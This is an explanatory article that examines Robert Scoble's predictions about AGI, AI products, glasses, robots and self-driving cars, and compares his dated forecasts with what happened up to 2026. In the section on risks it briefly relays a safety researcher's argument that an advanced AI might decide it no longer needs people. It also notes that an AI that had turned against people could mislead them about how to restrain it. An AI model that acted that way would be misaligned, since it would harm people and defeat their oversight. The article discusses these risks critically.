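# Robert Scoble's predictions of near-term AGI and AI-driven change

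## Who Robert Scoble is and where his predictions are recorded

Robert Scoble is an American blogger, author and technology evangelist, someone who works to win public support for a technology. He became known in the early 2000s for his blog, Scobleizer, and for the videos he made inside Microsoft. Since 2022 he has told a large audience, mostly on X (formerly Twitter) and in podcast interviews, that artificial intelligence is about to change work, media and life at home. These claims can sound like a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but determining whether he has made that forecast requires a good surviving record of his exact words and when he said them.

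### Career and books

Scoble grew up near Apple's headquarters in California and likes to call himself Apple's first child laborer, because at 13 he helped his mother assemble Apple II motherboards. He went into journalism and then joined Fawcette Technical Publications, which published a computer programming magazine. According to Silicon Republic's *Silicon Valley Insider* (2008), the conferences he organized there led him toward blogging. He told the podcast Behind The Bots in September 2023 that two people he worked with on those conferences persuaded him to start a blog in December 2000, when there were, by his count, only a couple of hundred blogs.

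Microsoft hired Scoble in 2003 as a technical evangelist. He helped run Channel 9, the company's video site, and filmed about 600 interviews by walking into people's offices with a $250 camera and asking what they were doing. *Scoble, Robert*, an interview page on the management writer Tom Peters's site, put his blog's readership at over 3 million a year. He left Microsoft in 2006 for PodTech, an online media startup. He made video shows for the business magazine Fast Company from 2008 and ran a site about startups for the hosting company Rackspace from 2009. In 2016 he joined UploadVR, a virtual reality company.

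In each job, Scoble did much the same thing: he found products early, met the people who made them and publicized what he saw. He says that the founders of Siri launched it on his show, that he was the 79th user of Instagram, and that he had the first ride in the first Tesla with Elon Musk. His access was real, but companies tend to give such access to people they expect to be enthusiastic.

Scoble's books move toward his present subject, AI. *Naked Conversations* (2006), which he wrote with Shel Israel, is about companies and blogs. They then wrote *Age of Context* (2013), on mobile devices and sensors, and *The Fourth Transformation* (2016), on augmented reality and AI. With Irena Cronin he wrote *The Infinite Retina* (2020), on spatial computing, in which the computer places images and controls in the space around the user. In *Scouting the AI Revolution*, a March 2023 interview on the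 AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said, "I've been watching AI because I care about augmented reality." Augmented reality glasses overlay digital images on the wearer's view of the world, so they need software that can work out what the wearer is looking at and saying. His interest in devices still shows in his predictions, since much of what he expects from AI involves physical objects such as glasses and humanoid robots.

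### How he gathers information

In the same interview, Scoble said he followed 38,000 people in AI on Twitter and was the only human to do so. He said he used the site to learn about the market and to "watch my investments." He also read research papers, because a technique in a Stanford laboratory might take five to ten years to reach consumers. He went to Silicon Valley parties too, where he said people know what is coming. By early 2026 he had spent about $2,000 building his own software to analyze posts on X.

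He also keeps public lists of companies and treats their length as evidence of AI's growth. In *The Threats & Opportunities of AI, VR, and Robotics*, a Some Future Day conversation from about August 2023, he said his list had 1,600 AI companies that "really didn't exist a year ago." A few weeks later, on Behind The Bots, he gave the figure as 3,350 and made the same claim. By July 2025 it was 6,600. Most of the increase during those few weeks of 2023 must have come from Scoble finding companies that already existed, so the list's length reflects his searching as well as the growth of AI.

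He also had not tried most of the tools he listed. "I've only used a dozen of these tools so far," he said in September 2023. He follows a very wide range of companies but knows most of them only superficially. He is well placed to notice early that many people have started working on something, but it is harder to tell from a list whether their products work.

### Business interests

Scoble's work depends on public interest in AI. In July 2025, the hosts of the podcast The Agentic Insider introduced him as founder and chief executive of Unaligned, which is also the name of his newsletter and podcast. The podcast's name came from a ten-hour flight beside an AI safety researcher, who explained how an AI might turn against people. The show is mostly about products. Scoble describes it in *Unaligned with Robert Scoble* as "the AI startup interview podcast," and episodes 18 to 23 each feature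 someone promoting a tool or service. In one, the founder of a robot vacuum company demonstrates the machine at Scoble's home, and the episode notes list its advantages over other vacuums: it does not clog with pet hair or chew up expensive rugs.

He has other ties to the field, including investments he mentioned in 2023 but did not name. He also has a news site, Aligned News, and works with the developer behind the X account @blevlabs. In early 2026 he described himself as the first person outside a company to use that developer's AI system. He rated its answers well above ChatGPT's, but he was judging a collaborator's work.

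X also pays Scoble a little. He joked on Behind The Bots that Musk "throws a coin every once in a while," but not enough to cover the bills. He said in the same conversation that his job was now to entertain the AIs, meaning the recommendation systems that decide who sees a post. He thought these systems eventually bury people who are sensational too often, and so do not simply reward exaggeration.

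Scoble's incentives mostly favor exciting predictions. They bring him readers and guests immediately, and if a date slips three years later, it does him very little harm. He also sees a biased sample, because he spends his days with founders who have something to show and presumably much less time with those whose product never worked. None of this makes a forecast wrong. An investor also has reasons to see clearly, and Scoble talks freely about the faults of the products he likes.

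### AGI, the singularity and what he is claiming

There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions differ widely. *When is AGI coming?* (Keegan and Molla, 2025), a tracker of AGI predictions, gives two. The charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Musk defines it as AI "smarter than the smartest human." A system that did most office work better and more cheaply than people, but was worse at physics than the best living physicist, would go a long way toward meeting OpenAI's definition and fail Musk's. A predicted year for AGI therefore means little unless the speaker says which definition applies.

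The singularity is a vaguer idea, a supposed point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or follow. Scoble uses the word largely for a set of devices that people will wear, live with or have implanted, so when he calls the singularity close, he is not predicting runaway machine intelligence. "Someday we're gonna merge. That's the singularity, right?" he said on Some Future Day, giving the example of a person with a Neuralink, a brain implant from one of Musk's companies. He added that Apple's glasses would do most of this by 2026 without surgery. Two years later he told The Agentic Insider that "we're headed toward the singularity" and that he was trying to make it happen faster. He listed brain-computer interfaces, robotics and 3D environments seen through glasses under that heading.

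Much of the confusion about Scoble comes from treating three claims as one: that AGI will arrive soon, that AI products will improve fast, and that daily life will change soon. He switches between them quickly, sometimes within one answer, but each requires different evidence.

The claim about products is the easiest to check. In September 2023 he said that AI would be "pretty damn good at writing code" in two or three years, and anyone who programs can compare the tools of 2023 with those of 2026. Forecasts about daily life depend on more than AI. He expected people to be wearing the glasses within five years, largely because prices were falling. A system for fighter pilots had cost a million dollars, a consumer headset was about to sell for under $4,000, and he predicted that in five years something lighter and better would cost less than $1,000. Optics, batteries and habit could all delay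 the glasses even if AI kept improving. Scoble knows that AI can advance faster than the public takes it up. In July 2025 he said that most people on the street had no idea what an AI agent was (a program that carries out tasks for a user), while San Francisco had a whole industry building them.

A claim about AGI requires AI to match people at nearly every mental task, including those that nobody has thought to build a product for. Fast progress in several products is some evidence for such a claim, but weaker evidence than it seems to someone watching them improve every month. Robot taxis could fill a city without AGI. AGI could also exist in a data center for some time before most households noticed much difference.

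### What survives of his predictions

Scoble's statements are scattered across platforms because he has kept moving to wherever the readers were. He once said, according to Silicon Valley Watcher, that he had stopped posting on his blog in favor of Facebook because major brands had told him they got the most traffic there. Most of his short predictions are now on X. An original post is good evidence of his wording and the date, but it rarely has room for his reasons. Many of the posts, including those from August 2022 about the then unreleased GPT-4, are easiest to find as other people's quotations or reposts. An accurate quotation shows what he said, but not what he wrote just before or after it, or whether he corrected himself the next day.

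Long interviews supply context that posts lack, such as the question he was answering, his hedges, and the friend or founder he was relying on. Their dates matter because he nearly always forecasts in relative terms, such as "in five years" or "by Christmas." The web page for the March 2023 interview is dated 1970, clearly a software default, but Scoble mentions in the interview that Microsoft had shown its new AI-equipped Office suite that morning, which dates it to March 16, 2023. On Behind The Bots, he refers to that morning's announcements of a new Alexa and the image generator DALL-E 3, so the five-year forecasts he made there run from September 20, 2023.

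The transcripts contain errors. Scoble's podcast, Unaligned, appears as "Online" in one and "Unwind" in another, and the transcript of Behind The Bots attributes one of the hosts' questions to Scoble. These errors seldom hide his meaning, but surprising figures and unfamiliar names are worth checking against the recordings.

Second-hand summaries are even weaker evidence. AI Biz Hour's *Robert Scoble on AI Agents, Autonomous Tech, and Our Rapidly Approaching Future* (2024) is a newsletter account of a live talk, and it gives two different wordings of the same prediction about self-driving cars. A bigger problem is that the issue is labeled May 2024 but discusses Manus, an AI agent that came out in March 2025. Scoble's prediction that Tesla and Waymo will "take over next year" could therefore refer to 2025 or 2026, and a reader who trusts the label will probably judge it against the wrong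 year.

### The missing date for AGI

There is no known forecast in which Scoble gives a year for AGI. In his three long interviews of 2023, with The Cognitive Revolution, Some Future Day and Behind The Bots, he gave years for glasses, robots and self-driving cars but not for AGI. The posts that other people have quoted do not include one either. His blog, his newsletter, Aligned News and his many other posts on X could still contain one.

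Scoble came closest to giving an AGI date in an interview on Behind The Bots. Host Hunter Kallay asked what AI would be unable to do for a long time. Scoble replied that breakthroughs were coming so often that it was hard to say what AI would not do in five years, which would be September 2028, and added, "I assume it'll do almost everything." He did not use the term AGI, and he did not say whether "everything" included physical work or what "almost" excluded. Later in the interview, relaying a safety researcher's argument, he took a 20-year view and said that AI would be better than humans at a lot of things, "maybe everything." A reader looking for an AGI date in the interview could defend either 2028 or 2043.

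He has also voiced doubts that are hard to reconcile with either year. In the talk that AI Biz Hour summarized, he said people can carry an idea from one discipline into another by something like divine inspiration. He did not know whether AI systems would ever be able to do this, "because they're really just mimicking patterns."

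## What he said about AGI and new models

### The friend with access to GPT-4

On August 20, 2022, nearly seven months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Scoble wrote on Twitter that the company had started letting a small group of people close to it try the model. GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict the text that comes next, and OpenAI had said very little about it. One tester was a friend of Scoble's who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. *GPT-4 is Almost Here, And it Looks Better than Anything Else*, published in Analytics India Magazine, quotes Scoble's post, which says the friend was about to tell him everything and then "remembered who he was talking to."

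The joke explains why the tip contains so little. The friend stopped talking because Scoble publishes what he hears, so Scoble learned that the friend was excited but learned almost none of the facts behind the excitement. The tip is decent evidence that people outside OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 and that at least one of them was impressed. It doesn't show what the model could do, how often it made mistakes or how it compared with GPT-3 on the same question. It is weaker still as evidence about AGI, because a tester can be astonished by a model's improvement over the last one even if it is still far from matching people at most mental tasks.

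Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and one of OpenAI's original funders, later confirmed that there was early access to GPT-4. In the opening of his book *Impromptu*, which his firm Greylock published on its site, he writes that he was using the model in July 2022, a month before Scoble's posts. He asked it how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a light bulb. GPT-3 had produced an old punchline unrelated to inspectors. GPT-4's joke had four inspectors, the last of them there to write a citation for using the wrong wattage. It also gave a serious answer that wrongly treated changing bulbs as part of an inspector's job. When Hoffman later asked for the fifth sentence of the Gettysburg Address, GPT-4 numbered the sentences and picked the right one. He expected ChatGPT to produce a more famous line from the speech.

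Hoffman was thrilled with GPT-4 and expected it to be somewhere between useful and essential to most professionals within a few years. He also said it sometimes gave him "fairly spectacular bullshit" and described it as "a very sophisticated prediction machine." He had used it for months and had good reason to want OpenAI to succeed, but he did not conclude that it was close to a human mind. Scoble's friend may have seen much the same thing, but readers could not have known that from the posts.

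### How the rumor spread

By November 2022, Scoble's posts were part of a larger set of rumors about GPT-4. Romero (2022) reported in a newsletter article, *GPT-4 Rumors From Silicon Valley*, that several sources expected a release between December and February. Analytics India Magazine gave the same window in an article whose opening follows Romero's very closely, and added Scoble's posts. A reader of both articles could easily have taken them for independent confirmation. The magazine did call Scoble's story "anecdotal evidence of sorts" and warned that excitement, or the lack of a reliable way to test the model, could influence such accounts.

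Other rumors in the same article held up worse than Scoble's tip, partly because they were much more specific. The head of the chip company Cerebras had said that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Other sources said that it would handle only text. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a couple of weeks after the predicted window, and could take in images. OpenAI kept its size secret.

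By January 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was tired of the rumors about GPT-4. *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023) quotes him saying in an interview, "The GPT-4 rumor mill is a ridiculous thing." He said that people were "begging to be disappointed" because they expected an actual AGI, which OpenAI did not have. He added that he didn't know where the rumors came from, but at least one source was OpenAI itself, which had shown the model to people who could hint at it without describing it. Altman had also joined in with a November post about the Turing test, which Analytics India Magazine ran alongside Scoble's. His complaint about AGI fits the general mood better than Scoble's quoted post, which doesn't mention AGI.

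### Gary Marcus's forecast

In December 2022, the scientist and author Gary Marcus made a forecast in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, based on information similar to Scoble's. He knew several people who had tried GPT-4, "and all were impressed." He guaranteed that it would blow minds but predicted that it would not be AGI.

As far as Marcus could tell from rumors, GPT-4 had essentially the same architecture as GPT-3, with more parameters and more training data. He believed that systems of this kind could not build internal models of how the world works, so he expected a bigger one to write more convincingly but still make the same sorts of mistakes. He thought people would be amazed at first, then find many of the old problems when they tested it carefully.

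He made seven predictions. GPT-4 would make stupid errors that were hard to foresee, reason unreliably, and state falsehoods fluently. Programmers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software. It would not be a general intelligence, and the problem of getting such systems to follow human values would remain unsolved. His last prediction was that large language models would turn out to be only part of the route to AGI, and he thought that by 2043 historians would say the field had overemphasized them.

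Most of the predictions about GPT-4 held up well when it launched. Kahn reports that it scored very high on a simulated bar exam and on many of the Advanced Placement exams that American high school students take, but poorly on the two in English. OpenAI said that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers. It still invented information, and users could get around its safety limits. OpenAI advised "great care" where the stakes were high.

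Marcus had made predictions about AGI that could be checked. He said that GPT-4 would not, without outside help, beat Meta's Cicero program at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably, or guide a humanoid robot well enough to make it as versatile as Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Nobody has shown GPT-4 doing any of these things.

Marcus's prediction about connecting the model to other software looks weaker. In September 2023, Scoble told Behind The Bots that many of the startups on his list ran on OpenAI's models, including one whose tool listened to therapy sessions and wrote detailed clinical notes. Marcus had said "reliably," which makes his prediction easier to defend, but many developers evidently found the output reliable enough to build a product on.

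Scoble's excitement was also justified, because GPT-4 was a large improvement. He said that the three founders of Siri, whom he had interviewed on stage, were shocked by how many things it did well that had been very hard to do with Siri's original technology. But when he asked ChatGPT what to order at a restaurant in Austin, it recommended six dishes. Four were excellent and the other two had never been on the menu, which gave some support to both men's views.

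In February 2026, Scoble said that Marcus was a needed counterbalance to his own hyping. This was a frank admission for a promoter, but it was about his tone. He did not withdraw any forecast, and he could value Marcus as a critic without agreeing with him about what AI will be able to do.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-6 Astra

Scoble reacted enthusiastically to later releases, but nearly always to what people could do with them. In September 2023 he said "shame on you" to listeners of Behind The Bots who weren't yet paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. He called that morning's Alexa and DALL-E 3 announcements "two bombs."

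In the same conversation, he said that ChatGPT "doesn't really know anything." He explained that it picks the next token, a word or piece of a word, so well that it fools people into thinking it knows how to write a college essay. A few weeks earlier, on Some Future Day, he had given the same explanation but then said that these models do understand "at some level" because of how their makers built them. He seems not to have settled the question, which he probably would have needed to do before declaring GPT-4 an AGI.

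Scoble's July 2025 interview with The Agentic Insider took place shortly before OpenAI was due to announce something for AI agents. He suggested having the conversation again in three hours, since they would probably have to change it. He was excited about the OpenAI product, which nobody in the conversation had tried, but he called a virtual companion that Musk had released that week "a lame example" of what was coming. He didn't use the term AGI about any of this.

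The term AGI sometimes comes from other people rather than from Scoble. He was the guest on Trust Factor's *Trust in AI, AGI, and Humanoid Robots* (2024), a podcast episode of more than two hours. The title is the host's, as is the description, in which the host talks about moving closer to a future in which AGI becomes a reality. The episode's 35 chapter headings cover robots, self-driving cars, privacy, warfare and Apple, and none mentions AGI.

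Scoble is not known to have used the term AGI for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, or for GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September. This is weaker evidence that he never did so than it would be for most people. He told The Agentic Insider that he had published 64 things the day before, and at that rate a single post about AGI would be easy to miss.

### The singularity reply

In a June 2026 reply, Scoble passed on a much bolder claim, made by the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross, that we are already in the singularity. A news summary then presented this as Scoble's own view.

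The summary's version is hard to reconcile with what he had said eleven months earlier. Talking to The Agentic Insider about brain-computer interfaces, he described a world 20 years away in which the devices could both read from the brain and write to it, and said, "that's the singularity." He noted that Neuralink's implant could only read. He thought ordinary people would probably not sign up for brain surgery for about 15 years, though he would do so sooner himself. If the June reply stated his own position, then in under a year he had either brought his date for the singularity forward by about two decades or started using the word for something else.

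The simpler explanation is that he was sharing what interesting people are saying, as he does all day. He may well have found the idea attractive, since people rarely pass on a view this striking if they think it is silly. But a repost or relayed opinion from someone who publishes dozens of items a day is poor evidence of what he would predict if asked directly. The claim in the reply is best attributed to Wissner-Gross.

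### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

While Scoble was relaying other people's claims, some prominent figures in the industry were making their own. According to *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026), published on June 6, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI had passed the AGI mark about three months earlier. That would be around March, when GPT-5.4 was released.

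OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose a later model, GPT-6 Astra. At the briefing for its launch on September 3, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Reece (2026), in *Reaching AGI*, quotes him leaving the question to the reader and adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most AI developers depend on, said, "AGI has arrived."

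When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept." OpenAI's charter had tied AGI to outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which someone could at least try to measure. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, and asked why his computer still couldn't automatically get his mother home from the airport.

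Researchers disagree just as much, and some think the date is much earlier. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that AGI arrived with the first large language models because they could take on an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did many badly. On that view, GPT-4 was AGI too, and Marcus's forecast was wrong. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet to learn. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has been using Astra and says it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. That is a demanding standard, since most people could not do everything Goertzel can.

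AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman named a definition or a test, and assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. Its best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Astra's score therefore depends a good deal on how much of the surrounding software counts as part of Astra. The organization that runs the test says that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

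Its other results are uneven. OpenAI reports 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. In the same month, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. The AGI Society counts this as evidence about what OpenAI can build, but warns against crediting one system with the work of several.

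Some of the older tests have no direct result for Astra, so the society relies on earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. The comparison also includes a list of ten very different tasks from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited that list in his response to Huang.

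## Why he expects rapid change and what he says about the risks

Scoble usually argues that AI is improving so quickly that its present faults hardly matter. He seldom claims that an AI product is already good enough. He made this argument most fully in an interview with Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, recorded on March 16, 2023, and released on May 9. The delay matters slightly because part of his argument is a countdown.

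### Judging AI by how fast it improves

When judging AI, Scoble says, "it's not where are you today. It's how fast is it improving." He says a friend who worked in computer vision told him that OpenAI was changing its model every hour to make it more accurate. He therefore thinks people who find ChatGPT too unreliable for their work, or its code too buggy, should ask how many more updates it needs "before it's perfect."

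Earlier in the interview, Scoble acknowledged that ChatGPT "doesn't really understand anything" in the way people think they do, and that it sometimes makes things up. He said programmers can catch these errors because invented code will not run, and ChatGPT can usually find the mistake when asked. Another friend had told him that a month of coding now took an hour.

This is hard to reconcile with "perfect." If a model invents things because of how it produces text, updates might make the inventions rarer for years without ending them. The hourly changes don't resolve this, because a company can change its software often without improving it much.

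### Twelve updates to a self-driving Tesla

His main example was his own Tesla, which has Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. Scoble said it took him to Santa Cruz, 40 minutes away on curvy roads with walls on both sides, at 55 miles an hour and more smoothly than he would have driven. Once it came up behind stopped emergency vehicles, slowed down, signaled and went around them.

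Scoble said Tesla owners got a major update every three months, and that "not many" more would be needed to prove to the world that the car "drives better than any human being." The numbers he offered were four, which would take a year, and twelve, which would take three. Counting from the interview, that gives a range of March 2024 to March 2026, though he was thinking aloud and it would be unfair to treat this as a firm forecast.

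Shortly before the three years ran out, on January 22, 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin with no human monitor in the car, in "a few" vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla expands unsupervised ‘Robotaxi’ area in Austin* (2026) reported that at the end of March, between four and eight of the roughly 40 cars in the city had no monitor on board, and Tesla was still supervising them remotely. Electrek put the service's crash rate at about nine times that of human drivers. That estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 reported incidents, but it is far from proof that the car drives better than any human.

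Driverless taxis were common by then, but they were Waymo's. Electrek reported that Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, with 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Scoble's listeners in 2023 would have been roughly right to conclude that AI would soon drive better than most people, but wrong to conclude that a Tesla would do it by 2026.

Tesla has moved faster since. By August its Austin fleet appeared to be operating entirely without monitors, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In September it added the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. By November 19 Tesla was carrying riders in eight cities in Texas and Florida, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a driver in every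 car.

Scoble was talking about a car he owned, though, and owners are still waiting for unsupervised driving. In October Tesla's head of AI said it would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert (2026) explains in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only inside its zones, most of which cover small parts of a city. At Scoble's pace of one update every three months, that would take at least 16 updates, and his car still would not drive him to Santa Cruz unsupervised.

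### Whether each update fixes as much as the last

The countdown works only if every update removes a similar share of the remaining faults. If each update removes half, four updates leave a sixteenth of the original faults and twelve leave about one in 4,000. If each removes a tenth, twelve updates leave 28%. The share may shrink over time, because engineers tend to fix common faults first. Rarer faults leave engineers fewer recordings to learn from, and each may need a separate fix. Updates can also introduce new faults.

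There is little direct evidence of how much one Tesla update fixes. The best comes from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, which had been investigating crashes in which glare or dust impaired the car's cameras and FSD failed to notice or to warn the driver in time. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 18, 2026), which is dated three years after Scoble's interview, Tesla started work on an update to address the problem in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine incidents the agency had identified.

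A third is a respectable share, since twelve updates that each removed a third of the remaining faults would leave less than 1% of the original faults. But "might have affected" is weaker than "would have prevented," nine crashes is a very small sample, and this update specifically targeted the fault in question. NHTSA still escalated the investigation, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

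Other faults have lasted too. In August 2026 a driver reported that version 14.3.7, three major versions after the one Scoble had been waiting for, had failed to stop at an active railroad crossing and nearly driven into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). In October Tesla said that it was building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking, years after Musk had called self-driving that depends on maps brittle. Lambert treats this as a reversal in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (2026), and Tesla does seem to have decided that more updates of the old kind would not be enough, even for something as common as speed limits.

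Scoble could not have judged the car's rare failures from his own trips. He cites a figure of about 40,000 American deaths a year in car crashes. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about one death for every 80 million miles. Someone who drives 15,000 miles a year would need more than 5,000 years to cover that distance. A smooth trip to Santa Cruz is good evidence that the car can handle curves, but it is almost no evidence of how often the car would kill someone.

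### Why the argument worked better for code

Scoble's reasoning held up much better for programming. In March 2023 he was excited that ChatGPT could write a short piece of code to place a phone call and then explain it line by line. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. People who dismissed AI coding in 2023 because of its bugs made the mistake he was warning about.

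Part of the reason is that mistakes in code are usually easy to recover from. A programmer can run the code, see it fail and have the AI try again within a minute, whereas a car that makes a mistake at a railroad crossing may not get a second attempt. A coding tool is also worth paying for long before it is reliable, because someone checks its work, while a driverless taxi has to be reliable first. The speed of improvement is therefore a fairly good guide to how useful a supervised tool will become, but a poor guide to when people can stop supervising it.

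### The safety researcher's warning

The safety researcher who sat beside Scoble on the flight home from Britain also reasoned from the trend, but reached a much darker conclusion. He said AI was already better than surgeons at seeing tumors in scans, and asked whether AI "25 steps down the line" would decide that it no longer needed people. Scoble told Labenz, "He freaked me out."

Scoble's retelling of the argument leaves out a step. Getting better at spotting tumors would not give a program the goal of getting rid of surgeons. The worry makes more sense for systems that pursue broad goals over a long time, since people might get in their way. The researcher may well have explained this in the ten hours available.

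In March 2023 Scoble expected people to build AI anyway and "not worry too much about the potential downsides 20 years from now." He was more hopeful on Some Future Day that summer. He accepted that fears about AI had some basis, but thought that as AI got smarter it would show people how to build guardrails, and he noted that Anthropic gives its AI a constitution to keep it on task. AI can help with safety research, but people would need an independent way to check its advice, since an AI that had turned against them would be an unreliable source on how to restrain it.

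He also sees smaller, more immediate dangers. He said a chatbot can lay out every point of view on abortion if asked, but it can also lead someone toward the extremes and make democracy work less well. He told Labenz that a human should still approve a $100,000 payment, so that the system doesn't "empty all your bank accounts."

### The China argument

Labenz asked what Scoble thought would be wise if he were in charge. "The problem is if you stop it, you stop all the productivity," Scoble replied. He said that would cripple the economy, and that China would not stop. He cited Volkswagen, which had made a digital copy of its factory floor. He had asked an employee when the company would add cameras and use AI to find inefficiencies in how people worked. The company couldn't, because German law restricts recording employees. Scoble said Chinese factories were already doing it and that jobs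 would move to China.

Labenz, however, had not asked about stopping AI development. A government can require tests or forbid particular uses while development continues. In the Volkswagen story, Germany accepted some lost efficiency to protect workers' privacy, without banning AI.

Scoble also thought China's larger population gave it a huge advantage, because "the AI that has more data wins." He said this happened every single time, then added "usually." His own example, Tesla, counts against this claim. NHTSA estimated that 2.4 million Teslas had FSD, and Scoble says his uploads gigabytes a day, yet Waymo was far ahead in March 2026 with a much smaller fleet.

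Labenz agreed that the race was a real problem but saw the poor relationship between the two countries as part of it. If the United States were friendlier with China, he said, there might be a "much better long term AI safety governance discussion." His point begins the main reply to the China argument, which is that each country can cite the other as its reason for not slowing down, so both may go faster than either would like. What China does depends partly on what America does, and assuming that China will never stop rules out an agreement before anyone has tried for one. If the safety researcher was right, winning the race would be no protection, because a runaway AI would also endanger the country that built it.

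Scoble still has a point about acting alone. A country that paused by itself would lose out and might not make anyone safer. An agreement would need a way to catch cheating. He told Labenz it would be better if Western countries worked together, but he didn't suggest including China.

### Regulation and surveillance

Scoble does want government to help people who lose their jobs to AI. On Some Future Day, he called for retraining and a debate about a guaranteed minimum income for them, but he doubted that either would happen. He said that Silicon Valley was full of "rapacious business people" chasing trillions of dollars and that only a couple of senators could hold a decent conversation about the technology.

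He is much less patient with rules that delay a product he thinks will save lives. When the host, Marc Beckman, told him that driverless cars were illegal in New York State, Scoble said that two of his high school friends had died in car wrecks and asked how many more tragedies it would take. In February 2026, he posted against the state's decision on robotaxis.

The argument is strong if the cars are safer. According to Electrek's figures, Waymo's cars were safer in March 2026 but Tesla's were not, so a state has good reason to ask each company for evidence, as California does. Lambert writes that Tesla still keeps drivers in its Bay Area cars because it doesn't want to give the state the data required for driverless operation.

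Also in February 2026, Scoble backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models. This fits his earlier praise for Anthropic's constitution. It is harder to reconcile with what he says about China, because if restraint at home gives an unrestrained rival an advantage, the Pentagon could object to a supplier's limits on the same grounds.

In July 2026 Scoble posted that he accepted AI surveillance for the sake of its benefits. He had leaned that way in 2023, when he described Germany's protection for workers as a handicap. He does care where images from cameras in the home are sent. He told Beckman that a virtual reality headset's cameras might catch a family member undressed, and he counted it in Apple's favor that its devices would process such images inside the house. Factory workers can't choose where their images are processed, because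 their employer owns the cameras and decides what to do with the recordings.

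## His dated forecasts compared with what happened

Scoble puts dates on many of his claims about products and daily life, and enough of those dates have passed to check his accuracy. This section measures each forecast from the day he made it. Where he gave a range, it uses the later end to be fair to him.

Scoble made his March 2023 forecasts on The Cognitive Revolution, those of August and September 2023 on Some Future Day and Behind The Bots, and several in July 2025 on The Agentic Insider. AI Biz Hour dated episode 137, a talk with Scoble, to May 2024, but it took place a year later. The show's *Silicon Valley's AI Revolution & The Future of Human-Machine Integration* (2025) is episode 165, from June 28, and its *AI Scams, Startups, Hacks, & Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) is episode 170, from July 4. At five episodes a week, episode 137 falls around May 20, 2025, when Google was presenting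 new AI agents at its annual conference. So when Scoble said in that talk that Tesla and Waymo would take over "next year," he meant 2026.

Double Tap's *Robert Scoble Talks Wearables In 2025* is undated, but the same interview appears to be in *Setting Up A New iPhone, The State Of Wearables In 2025*, which Double Tap released on February 11, 2025. Scoble gave another long interview in late February 2026, on the day OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding.

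| Forecast | When he made it | When it fell due | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple rebuilds Siri with AI | March 2023 | June 2023 | Wrong. Apple announced an overhaul in June 2024, then postponed much of it in March 2025. |
| Apple brings out a headset | March 2023 | June 2023 | Right about the announcement. Apple unveiled the Vision Pro on June 5. |
| Apple's headset is in living rooms | March 2023 | Christmas 2023 | Narrowly wrong. Sales began on February 2, 2024. |
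| A 3D world that people can talk to | March 2023 | Christmas 2023 | Wrong date. Tools like this arrived in 2025. |
| Apple sells a pair of glasses | March 2023 | Christmas 2025 | Wrong. |
| "A new world" | March 2023 | 2025 or 2026 | Too vague to score. |
| Humanoid robots do housework | March 2023 | About March 2027 | Not yet due, but very unlikely. |
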